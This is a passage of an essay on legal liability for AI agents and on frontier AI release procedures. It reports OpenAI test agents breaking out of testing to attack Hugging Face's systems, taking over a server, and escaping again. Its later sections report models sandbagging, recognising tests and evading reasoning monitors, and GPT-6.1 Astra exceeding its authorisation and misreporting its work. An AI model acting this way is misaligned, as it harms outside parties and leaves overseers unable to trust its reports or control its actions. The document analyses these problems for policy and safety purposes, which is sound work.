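American law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, which courts are more reluctant to compensate. For example, if a careless crane driver blocks a bridge, the shops on the far side usually cannot claim for lost business. Hugging Face has a better claim than the shops because the agents entered its own systems and took its own data, but OpenAI would still argue that the losses were mostly financial.

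Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument for breach was OpenAI's decision to relax the safeguards. He doubted it would succeed, because testing a less constrained model has benefits. But he was writing within days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has since disclosed the missing monitors, the decision on June 27 to let the run go on, and the restart on July 7 without the earlier findings. The case for breach now looks much stronger, because a jury could recognise these as failures of supervision without knowing how anyone trains a model.

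To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the attack probably would not have happened if OpenAI had taken care. OpenAI's replay of the incident helps its case, because OpenAI's expanded monitoring raised an alert in time, but OpenAI could answer that it had improved the monitoring with hindsight. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might then delay repairs, but they can treat a repair as proof that a precaution was feasible. Hugging Face might do better to rely on June 27, because OpenAI needed no new technology to stop the run and find out what the agents were doing.

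The harm must also be a kind a careful developer would have foreseen. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that the standards for such a case were "all a bit unwritten" because no agent had done this before. Calo warned that later defendants would not have that excuse.

The developer holds most of the evidence, so a victim may be unable to prove fault even where it existed. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts should use an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat the goals it pursued as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety measures as evidence of the standard of care. Records such as an agent's written reasoning could be useful under this approach, but that reasoning may reveal little about what any person knew. For example, Anthropic learned only by searching its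 records later that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real.

### How much care is reasonable?

Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions lower the probability of an accident without eliminating it, so B should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

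Suppose better isolation for a test would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. It would prevent 1.5% × $200 million, or $3 million, in expected loss, which is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it took care, so even with the better isolation it would bear the remaining expected loss of 0.5% × $200 million, or $1 million.

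| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $2 million |
| Chance of a $200 million loss | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss | $4 million | $1 million |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | $4 million | $2 million |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $4 million | $3 million |

Either rule gives the developer a reason to buy the better isolation. The rules differ in who bears the $1 million in expected loss from the remaining 0.5% risk. The developer bears it under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence because the developer has done all that a court would require.

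Strict liability gives the developer two further incentives. Suppose its engineers know of another fix that costs $300,000 and cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.2%. The fix would prevent $600,000 in expected loss, so omitting it is negligent, but a victim who has never heard of the fix cannot prove that. Under strict liability the developer has a reason to make the fix anyway. It also has to consider whether the test is worth running. If the results are worth $2.5 million to the company, it gains $500,000 by running the test under negligence and loses $500,000 under strict liability.

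In a real case nobody would know these probabilities so exactly, but rough figures are often enough to judge a cheap precaution. If monitoring its tests would have cost OpenAI $100,000 and an escape could cause $10 million in damage, monitoring only had to lower the chance of that damage by one percentage point to be worth the money.

### Product liability fits released models better

Manufacturers and sellers are liable for harm that defective products cause, including harm to bystanders. American courts are beginning to apply this rule to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as part of a trend. Many courts have yet to settle whether software counts as a product, because the traditional definition covers tangible goods.

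These product liability rules would help Hugging Face very little, because they apply to products that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the attack, and it was running the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, itself. The rules would fit the earlier hospital example better, because in that case the company had sold the agent to a customer.

Even then, the victim might have to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to proving negligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would drop this requirement for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) says the draft would also cover financial harm, as well as injury and property damage. Covering financial harm would remove one of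 Hugging Face's difficulties.

Product liability also becomes complicated when someone other than the developer changes the product. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which would bring frontier AI models under product liability, has a special definition of "substantial alteration" for such changes. These changes matter most for open-weight models.

### Reservoirs, tigers and dynamite

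Strict liability is much older than AI. In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held that he had to pay. Mr Justice Blackburn had set out the principle in an earlier judgment in the same case, holding that a person who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

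Contractors were also involved in 2026. If a similar rule applied to AI, Anthropic and Meta could not avoid paying for damage by showing that Irregular, their testing contractor, had left the internet connection open. But English judges have since narrowed the rule to cases where the dangerous thing escapes from the defendant's land and the defendant is using the land in an unusual way. An English court might not count an attack by agents over a network as an escape, because the model's weights stay where they are and only commands leave the building.

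Rules about animals divide the risks differently. People who keep tigers pay for the injuries their tigers cause, even if the cage was strong. Under the traditional rule, dog owners pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew their dog was dangerous, although many places have since passed stricter laws. Courts might treat a model with a clean record like an ordinary dog, and a model that has broken out of a test like a dog that has bitten someone. OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal server before the company restarted its tests on July 7, so even the traditional rule for dogs could have made OpenAI liable.

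American courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use, which excludes driving.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same legal category as dynamite, which covers activities that carry serious risks even after reasonable precautions. He made the comparison in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, and he sees the Hugging Face attack as confirming it, because the attack happened even though OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment.

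OpenAI's later disclosures showed that its precautions in July were weaker than Weil knew. The September 20 escape illustrates his argument better, because OpenAI had tightened its controls by then and the agent still found a gap.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for "abnormally dangerous." Porcaro adds that in a negligence case, judges and juries may have to work through the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability, they can skip this and ask whether the danger caused the harm. Strict liability would also make it harder for companies to leave the public with the costs of their experiments.

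Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, and most hacking damage is financial. A court might stretch the category to include an attack on a hospital or a power grid, but Hugging Face would have a weak claim. State legislatures could solve this by passing a statute that covers financial loss and lost data, which seems better than waiting for judges to extend the law case by case.

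The condition about common use is also hard to apply. Training and testing frontier models is rare because only a few companies can afford it, but using them is now ordinary office work. Under Porcaro's proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it would both be liable for the harm, and each would owe the whole sum if the other could not pay. A dentist whose scheduling agent broke into another company's systems could then owe millions, even though the dentist had no way to inspect the model. Weil's version concentrates liability on developers, who are best able to reduce the risk. Users should still pay when they are at fault, for example if they give an agent every password in the company and tell it to succeed by any means.

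Some developers are trying to settle who pays by contract. Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or the customer eventually pays, but it does not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to it and could still sue the developer.

Strict liability could also discourage useful work. In the example above, the developer cancels a test worth $2.5 million to it because the full cost is $3 million. If the test would also have helped other companies fix flaws, and those fixes were worth $1 million to them, cancelling it is a loss to society. Tests of dangerous abilities often have such public benefits, and a developer that had to pay for every accident in testing might test less. But it would not save money by releasing a dangerous model untested,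 because it would face larger claims after release, when more people depend on the model. This gives the developer a reason to test, though a weaker one for harm that victims can't trace back to it. Governments could partly solve the problem by paying for tests that benefit everyone.

Some scholars accept the logic of strict liability but would give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators set proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. The two approaches can work together. A regulator can forbid a release before anyone is hurt, which a damages claim cannot do, while liability gives companies a reason to reduce risks that no regulator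 has thought of.

### Developers who cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters a defendant only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million. On average, it would save money by not spending $60 million on a precaution that removed the risk completely.

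Compulsory insurance narrows this gap. Because an insurer may have to pay for the damage, it will want to inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor, so the developer pays for some of the risk in advance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which Weil was to propose requiring more insurance for models with greater potentially dangerous capabilities. The requirement would apply from internal deployment onwards, and perhaps earlier, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and were not on sale.

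Insurers also have limits. They can cover car crashes because these happen at different times to different people. A single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in one day, and a large enough disaster would ruin the insurer along with the developer. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by making plant operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. In return, it capped their total liability. If AI law copied the cap, developers would again have no reason to worry about damage above it.

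### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters when something smaller goes wrong. They would owe a form of punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, and the amount would reflect the catastrophe they risked.

Suppose a type of release has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an incident small enough for the developer to compensate, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss that nobody could compensate. The calculation runs as follows:

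1. The expected uncompensated loss per release is $1 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $10 million.
2. The developer can pay for this only when a compensable incident happens, which is once in 100 releases.
3. Each such incident must therefore carry $10 million × 100 = $1 billion in punitive damages.

Averaged over many releases, the developer pays $10 million per release, which equals the risk it imposes. It would save money by taking a precaution that removed the catastrophic risk for less than $10 million per release, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

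The right amount depends heavily on the odds of catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the right amount is $10 million instead of $1 billion. Such a disaster has never happened, so nobody has measured how often it occurs. Each side would therefore bring its own experts, and a jury would have to choose between estimates that differ a hundredfold.

Weil would also limit these damages to cases where the cheapest ways to prevent the small incident would also reduce the large risk. The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify, because better containment and monitoring would help prevent similar attacks and reduce the large risk. A restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies does not qualify. Weil acknowledges that without this limit, companies might work hard to eliminate the small incidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the large risk.

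Large damages could also lead companies to hide their role in an incident. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack, but a company that expected a $1 billion bill would be less willing to come forward. The scheme would need a legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for failing to report that are larger than the damages a company could avoid.

American courts would be slow to adopt any of this on their own. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless disregard of others. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face's losses came to $5 million, a $1 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. A charge on risky development would avoid that limit and could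 collect the same $10 million per release before any incident, although a government agency would have to estimate the odds.

### California and the European Union

In California, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

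The statute is narrow because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the victim still needs a ground for suing. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had chosen the target themselves, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the attack. The statute therefore addresses the simplest version of the responsibility gap but does not change the difficult part of a negligence case.

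The European Union has gone further to protect people harmed by products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and victims do not have to prove fault. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, for example because they failed to supply a security update. This rule suits models that developers run on their own servers and change after release.

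Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the damage, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. This could help victims a lot when the only good evidence is inside a neural network.

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed this date from the December 9 in the original text. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, but by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress.

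Countries can also choose whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping it, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence could be valuable to AI developers, but it becomes less so each time one of them publishes a report on how its models escaped, because the report adds to that knowledge.

Hugging Face could not claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help victims sue over AI under fault-based rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

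### Bills in Rhode Island and New York

Two state bills would come closest to making a company liable for an AI system's actions as it is for an employee's. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of an earlier version of the Rhode Island bill, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it dealt with cases in which an AI system does something harmful "that the user never intended".

The 2026 version of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if a human adult who did what the AI system did would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. If that depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind a person would have had in its place. The developer could try to rebut this, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

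A developer has a complete defence if the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same work, or if it performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. A developer would not be liable for a coding agent that can't fix a bug, but would be liable for one that breaks into another company to find the answer.

The bill does not cover harm that the user, or an intermediary who modified the system, caused intentionally or through negligence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and user. It would have to pay under the bill if it had been careful as a user, or under ordinary negligence law if it had not. Either way, Hugging Face could recover its losses if a court accepted them as "injuries".

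However, the bill's drafting needs work. It counts someone who creates a system by fine-tuning an existing model as a developer, but it also lists people who fine-tune as intermediaries. A company that retrains someone else's model could fall into both groups, leading to the kind of dispute the bill should prevent.

New York's version is narrower. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), it covers injuries to people other than users and applies only to models that cost over $100 million and exceed a computing-power threshold. Neither bill has advanced far. A Rhode Island committee recommended further study on March 26, 2026, and New York's Assembly referred its bill to a committee on January 7.

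### Washington prefers lawsuits but has not settled who can win them

As of November 9, 2026, the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright. The Trump administration nevertheless cites lawsuits in arguing against new regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The existing laws that the administration defends mostly require proof of fault or intent, whereas Bessent's principle sounds like strict liability.

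Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a bill that is closer to Bessent's words. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the override covered liability statutes, it could end the experiments in Rhode Island and New York before they begin.

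PYMNTS reports that a proposal by Senator Cynthia Lummis would give AI developers some protection from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, but only if the developers publish a model card and key design specifications. This makes some sense when a doctor can check an AI system's advice before acting on it, but much less when an agent acts before the doctor has seen anything.

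Government lawyers are already acting under existing laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry could lead to orders about how the companies operate, but it will not decide whether they owe anything to a company that their AI agents attacked.

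Congress may consider in 2027 who is liable for damage caused by AI. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on company liability and other AI issues, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would need President Trump's signature or, if he vetoed them, a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

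## How does a developer decide that a model may be released?

If someone harmed by an AI system sues the developer for negligence, the developer's own release rules will probably be among the first documents the court reads. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such rules, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out which risks the developer tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. Anthropic wrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy (2026). Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter requirements.

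### Choosing which risks to test for

A developer first has to forecast how a new model could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability qualify: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

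For each danger on its list, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who could do what with the AI system and how. Testers use these models to decide where to look, so nobody tests for a danger that the forecasters left out. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list because it did not fit the company's criteria. A year later the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The announcement of that framework (OpenAI, 2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks covered, so the legal requirements in effect led OpenAI to restore a danger it had dropped under its own criteria.

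The definition of severe harm also sets a very high threshold. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a company that looked only for catastrophes would have had little reason to test for that kind of attack.

### Measuring what the model can do

Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, as in OpenAI's July tests, and run it with the best available tools at its highest settings to find the most that a determined criminal could get out of it. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order what it calls a deep dive, in which human experts try to misuse the model or outside scientists run laboratory studies. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel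 of OpenAI leaders.

OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways of using the same model. Testers can also miss techniques that already exist. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

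A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect sandbagging should work around it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company's own biology tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. That is possible, but the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

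Tests can overstate a danger too. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one, so a high score doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

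### Deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

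The Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores alongside other evidence, including how good the tests were, so a lot depends on whether the developer requires evidence that a model has crossed a threshold or evidence that it hasn't. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

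Anthropic was right to treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold. A developer that does this wrongly spends money on safeguards it didn't need, but other people bear most of the risk if it wrongly treats the result as a pass.

### Testing the safeguards and the model's conduct

OpenAI next compiles a Safeguards Report. It lists each route to severe harm, the safeguard meant to block it, how well that safeguard worked in tests, and how much risk remains.

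The report treats malicious users separately from a model that causes harm on its own initiative. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. These arguments don't help much if the model itself goes beyond its task. OpenAI then has to argue that the model follows even vague instructions, that monitors would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need to cause harm.

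After the Hugging Face attack, tests of how a model behaves became a large part of the evidence used in release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied the model, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings. Another section covers whether it exploits a planted weakness while working on hard problems from ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that led to the attack. OpenAI also tested for deception about coding work and for unintended communication with other agents.

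A model that passes such tests without a failure may still fail occasionally in use. If it does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of tests it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and treats the rest as real, testers will observe a rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, about a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around 0.29% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

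In passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, if it hasn't already.

Developers can make tests more like real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast the model's misconduct by simulating its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Developers can also look for warning signs inside the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These classifiers may detect a plan even if the model leaves it out of its written reasoning, but they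 can miss patterns they weren't trained to find.

### Getting findings from outsiders

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, OpenAI brings them in only if it decides that a release warrants outside testing and suitable testers are available. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent and aligned model in the world. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI, an outside tester, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use.

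A tester who sees only the finished model can't check how the developer trained it or what happened during internal use. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman pledged.

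Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

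These terms are better than those of the summer's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. But the agreements came one day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the assessments to affect the decision to release it.

### Writing a safety case

A pile of test results doesn't explain why a model is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that does, with evidence for each claim. Apollo's task at OpenAI gives a good idea of the structure, because it will assess four claims about whether a model could secretly work against its developer:

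1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, monitors would detect that reasoning.

Writing the claims out shows how they are connected. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean record is weak evidence if nobody could have detected an attempt. The second is weak if the model recognises when it is being tested. A reader can also challenge each claim separately, which is difficult when a company says only that it tested its model thoroughly.

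According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now reviews the argument for a model's safety before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it knows least about how the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and internal messages, so the model's own conduct matters more. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent.

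OpenAI has called safety cases an aspiration, probably in part because some of the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. The company admits that it can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it can't yet make the claim that would matter most once a model has wide access. An engineer arguing that a bridge is safe can use the known strength of steel, but nobody has comparable figures for how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

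The rest of the argument can fail too, as OpenAI's safety case for its training run did in the escape of September 20. A safety case is still useful then, because it shows which assumption was wrong and which other jobs rely on the same assumption.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The company's leadership then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. A developer can also limit who gets access to a model, as Anthropic did when it gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations.

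The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's column combines version 3.3 of its policy, from May 2026, with the decision-making roles in version 2.2, from May 2025. Google DeepMind's column describes its framework as of September 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among the nine companies whose policies contained capability thresholds.

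| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of ability in areas such as chemical and biological weapons and AI research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Who recommends | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
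| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can only request outside review of Risk Reports | The board | No outside body |
| What the company publishes | System cards, Risk Reports, a safety roadmap | System cards with test results and reasons for release | Model cards and reports on the framework's tests |

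Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also had the power to approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects. This is a useful check on the evidence, but neither the Trust nor the reviewers can veto a release.

At all three companies, the people who recommend a release work for the company that will profit from it. OpenAI's advisers are among its leaders, and under its framework they are supposed to keep their demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, and can report suspected violations. These rights may be the strongest internal check on the executives, since employees are more likely than outsiders to notice if a summary omits an awkward result.

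### Watching the model after release

A developer bases a release decision on forecasts, so it has to keep checking them after release. But monitoring mainly detects the problems it was designed to find, so a month with no reported problems may only mean that some were missed.

If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards don't work as expected, it has promised to review whether they are still sufficient. It can then tighten the filters, restrict some users or withdraw the model from its servers. Its framework sets no number of incidents that would be enough for withdrawal. A company that decides this only after an incident does so while customers depend on the model and sales are coming in. It would be better to set a number beforehand, as testers already do when they choose the score that suggests a dangerous ability.

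### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's Astra models were a hard test of this procedure. On August 7, 2026, before it had released any of them, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this finding was preliminary, because the company could not rule that level out. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, many training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure environments, while others that met the requirements went ahead.

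The *Preparedness Framework* had a stricter-sounding rule, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

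On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The page also set out the safeguards that OpenAI thought this level required. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying users would follow within days.

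OpenAI's rule turned out to be much weaker than it sounded. The company decided when the finding that the model was Critical became official, wrote the standard for ending the halt, and judged that it had met that standard. It released the model 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI can argue that it kept its rule, because the model was only possibly Critical until September 1, and by then the company had specified the safeguards.

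The caution in August still delayed OpenAI's research, and the expanded monitoring used about 20% more computing power on the activity it covered. GPT-6 Astra was also far better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one test of exploiting software flaws, it got a perfect score, compared with 78.5% for Sol. It therefore needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI trained the released version to refuse advanced hacking tasks.

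On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company cited the model's conduct, not any new dangerous ability. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

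Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes further details from The Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. But it was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off. An agent that stops at every obstacle is useless, but OpenAI had already seen in July what very persistent agents could do when they were blocked.

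This is the best public evidence that tests of a model's behavior can stop its release. The two faults are also more dangerous together, because a user can't correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did.

OpenAI also had less to lose from the decision than it might have. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, and it sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A company that had been falling behind for a year would find it harder to withhold its only competitive product.

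OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Model | What OpenAI found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
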